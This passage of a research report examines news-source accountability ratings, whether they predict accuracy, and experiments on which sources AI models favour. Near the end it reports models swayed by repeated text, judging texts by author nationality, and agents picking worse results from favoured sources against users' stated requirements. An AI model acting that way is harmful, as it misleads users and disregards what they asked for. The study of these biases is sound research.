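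The Trust Project cites studies in which the indicators increased readers' trust. One of these, *The Search for Credibility* (Wojdynski and Varnum, 2023), which the Trust Project funded, tracked the eye movements of 79 adults as they read articles from six member outlets. On average, participants looked at information about the journalist for six seconds and at links to the outlet's standards for four. Those who spent longer on the standards links found the articles more credible. But every article came from a member outlet, so the study couldn't show whether the indicators help readers tell accurate from false reporting. A dishonest outlet might gain as much trust by displaying them.

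### Fact checks and public argument

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is an American website that rates the political leaning and factual record of news sources. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* counted 9,850 active sources in July 2026. Reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories from each source, and the primary editor has the final say. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* combines four marks, each from 0 (best) to 10 (worst):

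factual score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

Only transparency, which covers ownership, funding, authors, location and an "About" page, is plainly a process criterion. But corrections affect the score indirectly, because a failed fact check counts against a source only if it leaves the error uncorrected. An outlet with ten uncorrected failures and perfect marks on everything else scores 4.0. If it corrected all ten, its score would fall to 0 and its rating would rise from "Mostly Factual" to "Very High".

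An outlet that disclosed nothing about itself but had perfect marks for everything else would score 2.5, which is also "Mostly Factual". The formula therefore puts an open outlet that never corrects its errors in the same band as an anonymous one that makes none. In practice, MBFC typically lowers the rating of a source with poor transparency by another one or two levels and may class the worst cases as "Questionable". Its final ratings therefore depend more on accountability than the 25% weight implies, and they are harder to predict from the formula.

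MBFC relies mainly on fact-checkers affiliated with the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), whose code requires them to disclose their funding, ownership and correction policies. The 141 organizations that answered the survey for the IFCN's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026) made up 77.5% of the network, so it has about 180 in all, too few to check most of what the world's news sites publish. In the lead case, the newspaper and the anonymous website might both have no failed fact checks because nobody had checked either. MBFC's reviewers also look for false claims themselves, but five stories is a small sample. The scale also counts failures without dividing by the number of articles, which makes it harsher on large outlets like the *Daily Mail*.

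MBFC publishes a separate credibility rating out of 10, and part of it measures popularity. Two outlets with "High" factual ratings and the same strong political leaning start with 4 points. If one has existed for ten years and gets over three million page views a month, it gains 3 more points and moves from medium to high credibility. A developer who wants to measure accountability should leave those 3 points out. The *Methodology* describes no formal appeal process, though MBFC says it corrects factual errors when someone provides credible evidence.

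When Wikipedia's volunteer editors disagree about whether an article can cite a publication, they debate it on a noticeboard, and a summary page records the outcome for sources that come up often. The ratings range from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", which means that editors should normally avoid the source. Editors consider both process and output, including a publication's reputation for checking facts, but they have no formula for weighing the two. Anyone can read the arguments, and a new discussion can overturn an old result, which serves as an appeal. In 2017, editors of the English edition decided that the *Daily Mail* was generally unreliable, a different conclusion from NewsGuard's.

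### Where raters disagree

In *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability*, Pratelli and Petrocchi (2022) found that raters disagreed about process, even though whether a website names its owner seems easier to settle than whether its reporting is responsible. They compared NewsGuard's ratings of 31 Italian news sites with ratings they had helped produce for the Global Disinformation Index, another rating body. With a pass mark of 60 for NewsGuard and 50 for the index, the two agreed on 24 sites. The other seven all passed with NewsGuard and failed with the index.

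The two bodies mostly agreed about the content of articles, such as whether headlines matched the text. They differed on whether a site had statements about its editorial independence, funding and ownership. Pratelli and Petrocchi found this "very odd" and suspected that the two teams had carried out their reviews differently. One team may have required the statements to be easier to find than the other did. NewsGuard, for example, fails a site that names its owner only in a copyright notice or on a terms-of-service page, while another reviewer might accept that. The sample is small and from one country, but the result suggests that even simple process criteria need exact definitions.

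### What people look for

*Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (Heuer and Glassman, 2024) reports a study of how people judge a site without a rating. The participants were 23 members of the state parliament in Bremen, Germany, recruited as a politically varied group of laypeople, and 20 journalists from American news organizations. Each participant thought aloud while exploring three websites for about five minutes each. Other raters or fact-checkers had already found problems with all six sites used, so the study is better evidence of how people recognize a bad source than of how they recognize a good one.

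Heuer and Glassman drew eleven criteria from the 43 sessions. Four concern the articles (content, writing style, sources and professional standards), and four concern who is behind the site and how others see it (authors, ownership, political alignment and reputation). The other three are the site's design, its advertisements and its description of itself. The two groups differed most over advertisements, which 87% of the politicians considered but only 20% of the journalists. They also differed over authors, which 90% of the journalists considered but only 39% of the politicians. About half of each group considered ownership.

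None of the 43 used a corrections policy to judge a site. Some of the journalists looked for other signs of accountability. One site stated that its writers and editors were neither employees nor paid, and several journalists took this to mean that nobody was vetting the articles. Still, even professionals with a few minutes to decide ignored corrections policies, the mechanism that rating bodies reward most directly. An assistant that checked for corrections would add information that its users probably wouldn't look for themselves.

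According to Heuer and Glassman's comparison, NewsGuard covers seven of the eleven criteria, omitting political alignment, self-description, reputation and design. The Trust Project covers five: authors, self-description, professional standards, sources and design. Neither includes political alignment, although it was among the criteria participants used most. Heuer and Glassman suggest that NewsGuard has a commercial interest in appearing neutral. Omitting political alignment also keeps it separate from accountability. MBFC counts it, giving up to 3 of its 10 credibility points for a lack of bias.

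Heuer and Glassman also asked which criteria a dishonest site could fake. They considered six hard to manipulate: content, political alignment, authors, professional standards, sources and reputation. They reached this list by imagining what an attacker would do, and they invite others to test it. They call ownership easy to manipulate in the text but mark it as difficult in a summary table. Both ratings can be right, because putting a false owner's name on an "About" page is easy, while getting a false entry into an official register takes more effort and may be a crime.

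### What a machine could measure

Human raters can't keep up with every newsletter and council website that an assistant might retrieve, so a developer may want software to measure accountability. The easiest way is to read certificates that someone else has issued. JTI offers its data in machine-readable form, and Microsoft's search engine Bing already uses it in its algorithm. Members of the Trust Project label their page code with a vocabulary based on Schema.org, a shared system for describing web pages to machines. Anyone could copy those labels, so software should check them against the Trust Project's own list of members. If a source has no certificate, the software has to look for the accountability mechanisms themselves.

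**Corrections.** Software can find a corrections page, count its entries and compare their dates with the dates of the articles. It can also compare archived copies of an article to find changes that the publisher didn't announce, but it would have to distinguish a hidden correction from an ordinary update, such as a rising death toll. The average delay before a correction is a misleading measure because it leaves out errors that were never corrected. Suppose that, of the two newspapers in the earlier example, the first corrects 15 of its 20 errors after an average of ten days, and the second corrects four of its 80 after one day. The second would look ten times faster, even though it left 76 errors uncorrected. Delay should also be measured from the date the publisher learned of the error, which rarely appears on the corrections page.

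**Named authors.** Most news sites put the author's name in a predictable place, and a search can show whether that person has published elsewhere. But a machine would give credit to an invented reporter who has a plausible biography and penalize a real one who writes under a pseudonym for safety. It would also penalize *The Economist*, which by tradition leaves most articles unsigned. Heuer and Glassman thought social media had made authors harder to invent, but this is less true now that a language model can write years of posts for someone who doesn't exist.

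**Ownership.** Many countries have public company registers, and German law requires websites to carry an *Impressum*, which states who is responsible for them. One journalist in Heuer and Glassman's study said he would look for an organization's tax filings to see who funded it. Software could match the name on a site to these records, but the match may lead only to a shell company or a hired director. The software could also miss a newspaper that trades under a different name from the company that owns it. Even a correct match shows only whom a reader could hold responsible, and a propaganda outlet may be open about its owner.

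Some press councils publish lists of members and their rulings on complaints. Membership is easy to check but doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. The United States has no national press council, so no American newspaper could get credit for belonging to one. In Britain, the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* chose not to join the main press regulator and have their own arrangements for complaints. Like a count of corrections, a count of rulings against a newspaper rises with the number of readers who complain as well as the number of errors, and an outlet outside the system would have no rulings against it.

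**Court judgments.** Many countries publish court decisions, and software could search them for defamation cases against a publisher. It would first have to match the company named in the case to the website, then determine who won and why. Losing on privacy or copyright grounds doesn't show that a publisher was inaccurate. A settlement usually leaves no judgment, so a publisher that settles with everyone it defames could look better than one that defends an honest mistake in court and loses. The software would also need information about which courts are trustworthy, since a conviction for insulting a president may count in a newspaper's favor.

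Some automated methods don't use these records. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) estimates a site's reliability from its position in a network of news sites and compares the estimates with NewsGuard's scores. This method could cover sites that no human has rated, but it wouldn't show whether anyone can hold them accountable for an error. Pratelli and Petrocchi think software could take over the tests on which their two raters agreed, but those tests, such as whether a headline fits its article or the language is sensational, are output criteria too.

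For most small sources, software would find only some of this information. A village newsletter might have a named editor but no corrections page, no company registration and no press council to join. If a developer recorded each gap as a zero, the newsletter could score about the same as a site that hides its owner. It would be better to record the gaps as unknown and let the assistant be less certain about the newsletter, at least until someone reports an error and can see how the editor responds.

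## Do accountability ratings predict accuracy?

A rating helps an assistant only if highly rated sources make fewer false claims. There is good evidence that rating bodies agree with one another, but weaker evidence that their scores match the accuracy of what sites publish. There is almost no evidence on whether process criteria, such as publishing corrections, help predict accuracy once a source's record is known.

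### Agreement between raters

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings that together covered 11,520 website domains. The raters included NewsGuard, MBFC, Ad Fontes Media and a group of professional fact-checkers. Correlations between the sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

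The sets of rated domains only partly overlap. NewsGuard had rated 8,178 of the domains and the fact-checkers just 60. Lin and colleagues estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones, then calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variation between domains. It captured 68%. This suggests the raters mostly measure one common quality, but the figure is less reliable than the correlations because so many ratings were estimated.

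The raters agree more about how sites rank than about what scores they should get. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fact-checkers scored 80% of their domains below 0.60, while Ad Fontes scored only 29% of its own that low, partly because the two rated different sites. Raters can also disagree sharply about a single site, as with Common Dreams, a left-leaning outlet that got 0.75 from MBFC and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

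Lin and colleagues suggest that the agreement may reflect real differences in journalistic standards. The raters could also agree because they share criteria, evidence or biases, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias common to every rater would remain in the combined score. Suppose that three unrelated factors account for the variation in each of two raters' scores: the accuracy of the sites (40%), their resemblance to traditional newspapers (40%) and the rater's own random errors (20%). The two raters' scores would correlate at 0.8, but each would correlate with accuracy at only √0.4, or about 0.63. If resemblance to a newspaper accounted for 80% of the variation and accuracy for none, the raters' scores would still correlate at 0.8.

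NewsGuard and MBFC probably share some evidence. The version of NewsGuard's criteria that Pratelli and Petrocchi reproduce counts false stories found by journalists "at NewsGuard or elsewhere", and MBFC relies mainly on outside fact-checkers. One prominent fact check can therefore lower a site's score with both.

Pratelli and Petrocchi's comparison of NewsGuard with the Global Disinformation Index also shows that raters can agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reasons. Since NewsGuard passed 27 of the 31 sites and the index passed 20, they would have agreed on about 19 if they had handed out those passes at random, compared with the actual 24. Their agreement on each of NewsGuard's criteria varied enormously:

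| NewsGuard criterion | Type | Sites rated the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Separating news from opinion | Output | 100% |
| No deceptive headlines | Output | 97% |
| Responsible gathering and presentation | Output | 94% |
| Names of content creators | Process | 84% |
| No repeated false content | Output | 71% |
| Correcting errors | Process | 52% |
| Ownership and financing | Process | 32% |
| Labels on advertising | Process | 23% |
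| Who is in charge | Process | 16% |

Two people flipping coins would agree about half the time, so carelessness alone can't explain agreement of 16%. One rater must have been consistently stricter, and Pratelli and Petrocchi found that the index was harsher on some outlets. The index's criteria also don't match NewsGuard's exactly, especially for advertising labels. Even so, a developer who switched from one rating body to the other could keep most of the overall verdicts while changing which sites count as accountable.

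Luehring and colleagues tested the narrower question of whether NewsGuard's ratings are consistent over time. Their full paper, *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, reports that its ratings and coverage have been relatively stable since 2022, particularly in the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada. According to a summary of the paper, NewsGuard reviews a site every 249 days on average, but a site's score changes only about every 570 days. The average score in the database fell from 71.8 to 63.6 between 2019 and 2024, mostly because NewsGuard added low-scoring sites.

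A single site near the pass mark can still distort results. When the German tabloid *Bild* fell below the 60-point pass mark, the measured share of untrustworthy links posted by politicians of the AfD, a far-right party, roughly doubled. Stable scores make research easier to repeat, but they can be wrong. Luehring and colleagues say they "can't validate" the NewsGuard database.

### Do higher-rated sites publish fewer falsehoods?

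Ratings separate notorious sites from mainstream ones. NewsGuard rated 88% of the sites on a published list of fake-news publishers as unreliable and 99% of a list of mainstream news sites as reliable, according to *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*. But both lists are based on earlier judgements of the sites, and telling these extremes apart is easier than judging which of two ordinary newspapers is more accurate.

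A better test is to read what people share from each group of sites. In *Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19 are less likely to spread misinformation*, Broniatowski, Kerchner and colleagues (2022) sorted sites into three groups using NewsGuard and MBFC scores, and put government and academic sites in the top group. Annotators read 3,000 posts from the first months of the pandemic, looking for egregious falsehoods, conspiracy theories and misleading uses of data about COVID-19. They found misinformation in 5.3% of posts linking to the top group and 8.5% of those linking to the middle group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rate for the bottom group was about 20%, 3.67 times that of the top group.

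The ratings therefore identified a group of sites with a much worse record. But about 80% of the posts linking to those sites contained no misinformation by this definition, so an assistant that rejected them all would discard about four such posts for every false one. Some of those posts would be no loss, since a post can be free of explicit falsehoods and still not be useful. The annotators also counted news reports that repeated a false claim, so some of the 5.3% came from articles trying to debunk it.

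Only 2.6% of the domains in the study had a rating, but they received 47% of the links. Of the sampled posts that linked to unrated sites, 7.3% contained misinformation, which was not significantly different from the rate in the top group. An assistant that treated unrated sites as unreliable would have distrusted over half the links for little reason.

Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) found a much worse record. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, they checked a sample of articles from 120 low-credibility sites and concluded that the "vast majority" were some type of misinformation. Fact-checking and news organizations had already identified these sites as routinely publishing such material, and "some type of misinformation" is a broader category than explicit falsehoods about one disease. How well a rating seems to predict accuracy therefore depends heavily on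 what counts as inaccurate.

Ratings can also help when an assistant looks for corroboration. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), participants used Google to check recent articles that professional fact-checkers had also assessed. When the article was false or misleading, 38% of participants saw at least one result from a site that NewsGuard scored below 60, compared with 15% when it was true. If an article had a 50% chance of being false beforehand, seeing such a result would raise that chance to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.15), or 72%. The results sometimes included the article itself, which probably makes this signal look stronger than it is.

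Participants whose search results included at least 10% low-scoring sites were more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched, but those who saw only sites scoring above 85 were not. Aslett and colleagues note that low-quality sites often reuse one another's stories, so an assistant that only counted matching reports could mistake copies for independent confirmation.

### What one score for a whole site loses

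A domain-level rating gives everything a website publishes the same score. This matters most when a doubtful site publishes something true, which is common. In *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) collected ten popular headlines from each of 60 publishers (20 mainstream, 20 hyperpartisan and 20 fake-news sites). About 2,000 people across two studies rated the headlines' accuracy without seeing the publisher. Participants in both studies found 120 of the 400 hyperpartisan and fake-news headlines plausible. Dias, Pennycook and Rand then fact-checked those 120 and found that 65 were entirely true and 34 contained some falsehood, but could find no evidence either way for the other 21.

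In a further experiment with 2,007 Americans, naming the publisher mainly lowered belief in plausible headlines from distrusted sites and raised belief in implausible ones from mainstream sites. Since most of the plausible headlines from distrusted sites were true, Dias, Pennycook and Rand warn that emphasizing publishers could make readers worse at telling truth from falsehood.

This is a strong argument against rejecting such headlines outright, but not against trusting them less. Of the 99 headlines that the researchers could confirm as true or false, 66% were true. If 95% of equally plausible mainstream headlines were true, readers would be right to trust the distrusted sites' headlines less. The study didn't fact-check the mainstream headlines, so it can't show whether knowing the publisher would have helped readers judge accuracy.

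In Aslett and colleagues' study, too, many articles from low-quality sites were probably true. The researchers took three of every five articles from such sites, so about 93 of one batch of 155 should have come from them. Fact-checkers judged 102 of the 155 to be true. Even if the other 53, which were false, misleading or impossible to settle, all came from low-quality sites, about 40 of the articles from those sites would still have been true.

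Respectable sites publish false claims too. The *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) uses software to match medical articles to fact-checked claims and determine whether each article supports or contradicts the claim. The software labeled 17% of the matches from reliable sources false and 20% true, and the rest involved claims with no known verdict. Nearly half of the matches with a verdict were labeled false. This is not the error rate of reliable medical sites, because fact-checkers pick doubtful claims to check and the software makes mistakes, but it shows that a source's reliability does not guarantee accuracy on disputed claims.

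A site's score also hides differences between its authors, sections and suppliers. Lin and colleagues point out that low-quality sites often reprint accurate stories from agencies such as the Associated Press. They excluded YouTube, Medium and ten other domains because these are not typical news sites, and one score could hardly describe everyone who publishes on them. In its *Consensus Credibility Scores*, the fact-checking organization Science Feedback converts a ranking of world universities into domain ratings by giving all 892 university domains the maximum score, but a university's research record is a weak reason to believe a student's personal page on the same domain.

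Readers who have already seen part of an article may gain little from knowing its publisher. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, asked 1,128 Americans to rate the headlines and opening lines of 207 articles that Facebook had flagged for checking. Half of them also saw the publisher's domain. Seeing the domain raised the correlation between the crowd's ratings and those of professional fact-checkers by only 0.03 to 0.06. A crowd of 26 would rank a true article above one that was not true 86% of the time with the domain and 83% without it.

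The gain might be larger for a random sample of news, since Facebook's selection favoured articles that its models had already flagged as possibly false. The three fact-checkers' ratings were also an imprecise standard of truth. Their average correlation with one another was 0.62, and all three fact-checkers put an article in the same category only 49% of the time. Even a perfect rating of sources would therefore look imperfect when measured against these ratings.

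### Do process criteria add anything?

No published study appears to have tested whether a site that corrects its errors publishes fewer false claims than a site with the same record that doesn't correct them. Heuer and Glassman wrote in 2024 that it was still an open question which reliability criteria are useful in practice. NewsGuard's total score can't show whether accountability predicts accuracy, because it includes 22 points for avoiding false content, and any correlation between the total and accuracy would partly reflect those points.

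The closest analyses concern how the criteria relate to one another. According to the summary of Luehring and colleagues' paper, NewsGuard's results on false content and on deceptive headlines have a correlation of 0.9. Both are output criteria, and the finding does not cover corrections.

*Credibility and Transparency of News Sources* (Aker, Kevin and Bontcheva, 2019) reports NewsGuard's results for 673 sites, with separate averages for transparency (ownership, advertising labels, who is in charge and named authors) and for the other five criteria, which include corrections. Sites that MBFC placed in its least biased group earned 96% of the points for those five criteria and 88% for transparency. For the group that the paper labels "fake news", the figures were 17% and 42%. The "fake news" sites were less transparent on average, but transparency separated the two groups much less sharply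 than the other criteria did. The comparison is also partly circular, because MBFC considers transparency when it classifies sites.

Among ordinary local outlets, there may be hardly any differences in record for the process criteria to predict. In Spotlight PA's *Pennsylvania News Integrity Report*, 99.4% of the state's outlets passed NewsGuard's criterion on repeatedly publishing false content, while 70% passed the one on gathering and presenting information responsibly. Researchers would need a finer measure than pass or fail, such as the share of false claims in a random sample of articles. With that measure, they could estimate

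log-odds that the next claim is false = *a* + *b* × past error rate + *c* × process score

and see whether *c* is below zero, which would mean that accountable sites make fewer errors than their past record predicts. The fact-checkers shouldn't know which site a claim came from, or its reputation could influence their verdict.

Process criteria should matter most where the record is short. Suppose accountable sites get 5% of articles wrong on average and unaccountable ones 20%, and an assistant gives that average as much weight as 20 checked articles. (The numbers are invented.) Before anyone has checked either of two sites, the assistant expects error rates of 5% and 20%. If fact-checkers then examine 200 articles from each and find 20 false ones, the estimates become:

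- Accountable site: (1 + 20) / (20 + 200) = 9.5%
- Unaccountable site: (4 + 20) / (20 + 200) = 10.9%

The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to less than 1.5. On these assumptions, a corrections policy is useful evidence about an unfamiliar newsletter, but it adds almost nothing to what is known about a site whose work others have checked hundreds of times.

### Other ways to predict accuracy

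Few sites have a record that long. *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset of 2,672 low-credibility domains, found fact checks in Google's index for only 67 of them, or 2.5%. Five domains accounted for 115 of the 332 checked claims. A developer who relied on fact checks alone would know almost nothing about most of these sites. A site's age isn't a good substitute, because the median domain in the dataset was 14 years old.

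The political diversity of a site's audience may also predict its reliability. *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues, 2022) combined the browsing records of 6,890 Americans with expert ratings of news sites. Sites with more politically mixed audiences tended to have higher ratings, and taking audience diversity into account produced recommendations of more trustworthy sites. This may be because a site that misleads readers in favour of one party drives away the other party's supporters. But the measure would underrate a careful newspaper in a town where nearly everyone votes the same way. It also requires browsing data, which few developers have, and the study compared it with expert ratings instead of checking the sites' claims.

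Links from other websites are easier to collect. Aker and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.66 between a site's NewsGuard score and its number of links from government websites. Facebook likes had a weak negative correlation with the score. Links partly measure official status and popularity rather than accountability.

It is also possible to ignore the publisher and read its articles. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites, divided equally between MBFC's low, medium and high credibility ratings. A language model compared each article with evidence from Google and looked for political bias, propaganda and deceptive titles. It saw the text but not the site's name. The system gave recent articles more weight, using

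weight = 1 / (years older than the site's newest article + 1)

so an article from the newest year counted fully and one from nine years earlier counted a tenth as much. A simple decision tree then used the weighted results to predict MBFC's rating. It was right for 88.4% of sites, compared with 83.4% when it ignored the dates. On 60 sites whose articles all appeared after the model's release, its accuracy was 92%, while GPT-5.5, which rated the sites from its own knowledge, scored 56%.

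The system received no information about corrections or owners, yet it reproduced most of the ratings from MBFC, which considers transparency when it rates sites. Either transparent sites usually publish better articles, or transparency rarely changes which of the three ratings a site gets. However, the system was predicting MBFC's opinion of each site, so copying a mistaken opinion would count as a success.

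Its mistakes came from sites with few articles. One site had four articles from 2016 and one from 2025, so the newest carried 71% of the weight, and a single misjudged article raised the site's predicted rating from medium to high. In their error analysis, Eldifrawi and colleagues found no mistakes among sites with eight or more articles, and they recommend using more than eight recent ones. For a site that has published only two or three articles, an assistant would have to assess the claims themselves and use whatever it can learn about who runs the site.

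## Which sources do AI systems favour now?

AI models already favour some sources over others, even without accountability ratings. A model has a source preference if the named source changes how much it favours the same information. In experiments, most models favour government bodies and newspapers over individuals, and popular sources over obscure ones. But no published experiment appears to have varied whether a source corrects its errors or answers to anyone for them, so these preferences may have little to do with accountability.

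### Conflicting facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, dating from July 2024 to March 2025. Each model read two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. Because the subjects were fictional, the models couldn't have learned the right answer in training, and the researchers made both values equally plausible.

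The sources were also invented. They included newspapers and civil registries in fictional towns, people with ordinary names, and accounts with random usernames such as @GrantedMortal7505. An invented newspaper has no reputation of its own, so any advantage it has must come from looking like a newspaper.

To measure that advantage, they compared the model's answers with and without the sources:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

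Here P(A) is the probability that the model gives to answer A, and a positive result means that naming the sources raised it. In an invented example, one page reports lead in two schools and another reports it in eleven. Without knowing the sources, a model gives "two" a probability of 55%. If this rises to 75% when the model is told that "two" came from a newspaper and "eleven" from a social media user, the source preference is 20 percentage points. The subtraction removes any tendency to choose "two" for other reasons. The researchers averaged the results over 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables, showing each pair in both orders.

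Overall, the models ranked government first and newspapers second, with people and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured information with any named source over information marked "No source available", even when the source was a random username. A label alone was therefore enough to make a claim more persuasive, although nobody could be held responsible for an invented user's errors.

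All the models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Most models slightly favoured local newspapers, people with academic titles, women and older people.

A careful reader would say that the question can't be answered from two equally plausible tables. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", but with the sources named, only one of the 13 models gave it an average probability above 50%. Eleven still ranked the sources in the same order. An assistant could therefore give the parent in the lead case a confident answer based on little more than the type of source.

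### Repeating a weak source

The ranking is easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set a government source against social media users in three ways and measured how far the average preference moved:

- When two users each had their own copy of the same table, it moved 34 points, and every model now favoured the users.
- When one user's table appeared twice, it moved 30 points, and every model favoured the repeated table.
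- When both users' names stood above a single table, it moved only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government.

The models responded strongly to repeated text but weakly to a second source's name, although only the second name could indicate independent evidence. If a search returned several copies of an anonymous site's false claim, an assistant with this weakness could favour that claim over a newspaper's report.

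The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. This strengthened the original preferences slightly, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking.

They had more success with training. They took Gemma 3 4B, a small model from March 2025, and made a copy. The original (the teacher) stayed fixed while the copy (the student) learned to give the same answers whether or not a table was repeated. The training minimized

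loss = 0.2 × KL(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, no repeat) + 0.8 × KL(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, repeat)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's, and the second penalizes the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

Suppose the teacher gives a newspaper's answer a probability of 70% when each table appears once. The untrained student also gives it 70% in that case, but only 40% when the rival table appears twice. The first term of the loss is then zero. The divergence in the second term is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18, so the loss is about 0.15. Training reduces the loss by moving the student's 40% back towards 70%.

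The student was trained only on newspapers and people, but the training generalised to government sources and social media users. When a government source faced an unattributed claim, the training combined with a prompt to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the preference for the government source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. When a government source faced a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, but the preference for the government source rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

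The method is designed to protect whatever preferences the teacher has. If the teacher favours official sources for bad reasons, the student will too, and its preference will be harder to change through argument.

### The same article under different names

Models could have learned the reputations of real outlets from their training text. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models released between July 2024 and April 2025, including GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and Phi-4. In one test, a model chose which of two named outlets had higher journalistic standards. In another, it read two paraphrases of the same article, each labeled with a different outlet, and chose the paraphrase that better met those standards. The researchers ran similar tests with academic journals and shopping sites. The larger models generally had stronger preferences,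 and models with strong preferences mostly agreed about which outlets were better.

A model's answers about sources are a poor guide to how it uses them. Khan and colleagues calculated how often each source won its comparisons, then took the standard deviation of those win rates. It would be about 30 percentage points if a model always followed a strict ranking of the outlets. For a set of American news outlets, GPT-4.1 Mini's standard deviation was 29 points when it was asked about the outlets directly, but 18 when it chose between articles. For shopping sites, GPT-4.1 Nano's fell from 24 to 4.

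A model's choices can also show the opposite of its stated preference. When GPT-4.1 Mini saw only the number of followers each source had on X, it seemed to favour fewer followers when asked directly but more followers when choosing articles. Schuster and colleagues found similar reversals in 38 of 195 comparisons between models' stated preferences and their choices. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant favours accountable sources will therefore have to test how it chooses between documents.

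Preferences also depended on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons for papers about health but 19% for papers about computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. This is encouraging for accountability weighting, since a mechanism should count only for the claims it covers, and a model that already distinguishes between subjects might learn to apply that limit. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover many subjects.

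Some preferences were harder to defend. Models treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave the year of its founding or the number of years since. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the organization's name, but in only 53% when given the handle @apfactcheck. The model apparently failed to identify the organization from its handle, though the same organization was answerable for the content in both cases.

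#### News stories from across the political spectrum

Khan and colleagues also used real articles from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose one of three articles to publish. The researchers showed the model each article's title and text, with or without the outlet's name. Showing the names substantially changed which articles most models chose, generally in favour of left-leaning and centrist outlets.

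When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, articles from right-leaning outlets did better under the name of a left-leaning or centrist one, so the preference was partly for the outlet and not just for its writing or politics. Smaller models had weaker preferences.

Telling the models to ignore their preconceptions and judge only the quality of the article did little to reduce their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets, and sometimes increased it. Prompts worked well in a separate test where models chose between sellers on Amazon. When told to prioritize price, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest option 70% of the time, up from 48%. It may be easier to make a model consider a stated fact than disregard a reputation. If so, telling an assistant which outlets publish corrections is more likely to work than telling it to be unbiased.

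Khan and colleagues also checked whether models favour the outlets mentioned most often in their training data. They searched ten large collections of training text for documents that mentioned both an outlet and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in more of these documents than CNN or the BBC, but it ranked low and they ranked high, so frequency alone doesn't explain the rankings. What people wrote about each outlet probably matters more, and some of that would have concerned its errors and how it handled them.

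According to *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a University of Zurich news item, models in a study at the university judged identical texts differently depending on the stated author. They were strongly biased against Chinese authors and generally favoured humans over other AI systems. A writer's nationality doesn't show who will answer for an error, so the bias against Chinese authors is a source preference unrelated to accountability.

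### Agents that search for themselves

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what the model would read. For *Source Preference in the Wild* (October 2026), Song, Park and colleagues instead let 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The models ranged from older ones such as Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) to recent ones such as Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026), and included GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They handled 4,822 requests, each with requirements such as a maximum price.

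Sources differ in what they offer, so a site might win more often because it has better hotels. To allow for this, another model judged which requirements each result met, without seeing where it came from. The researchers compared only results that met the same requirements, and they rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position. They then gave each source a rating β, using a statistical model that also ranks chess players, and converted it into a preference score:

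preference score = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + *ν*e^(β/2))

The number *ν* accounts for ties, in which the agent selects both results or neither. A source with an average rating has β = 0 and a score of zero. With β = 0.5 and *ν* = 2, the score is about 0.12, which means the agent would select the source's results 12 percentage points more often than equally suitable results from an average source.

All 12 models had significant preferences in all three areas. Among the most common sources, the median score was +15 points for those that a model favoured and −18 for those it avoided. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. All four companies are large and well known, so fame can't fully explain these preferences.

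The agents' source preferences could outweigh the requirements in the request. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met every requirement the other did, plus one more, counting only cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two. When both results came from neutral sources, the agent chose the worse one in 19% of cases (the median across models and tasks). This rose to 68% when the worse result came from a source the model favoured and the better one from a source it avoided, and fell to 2% when the sources were reversed.

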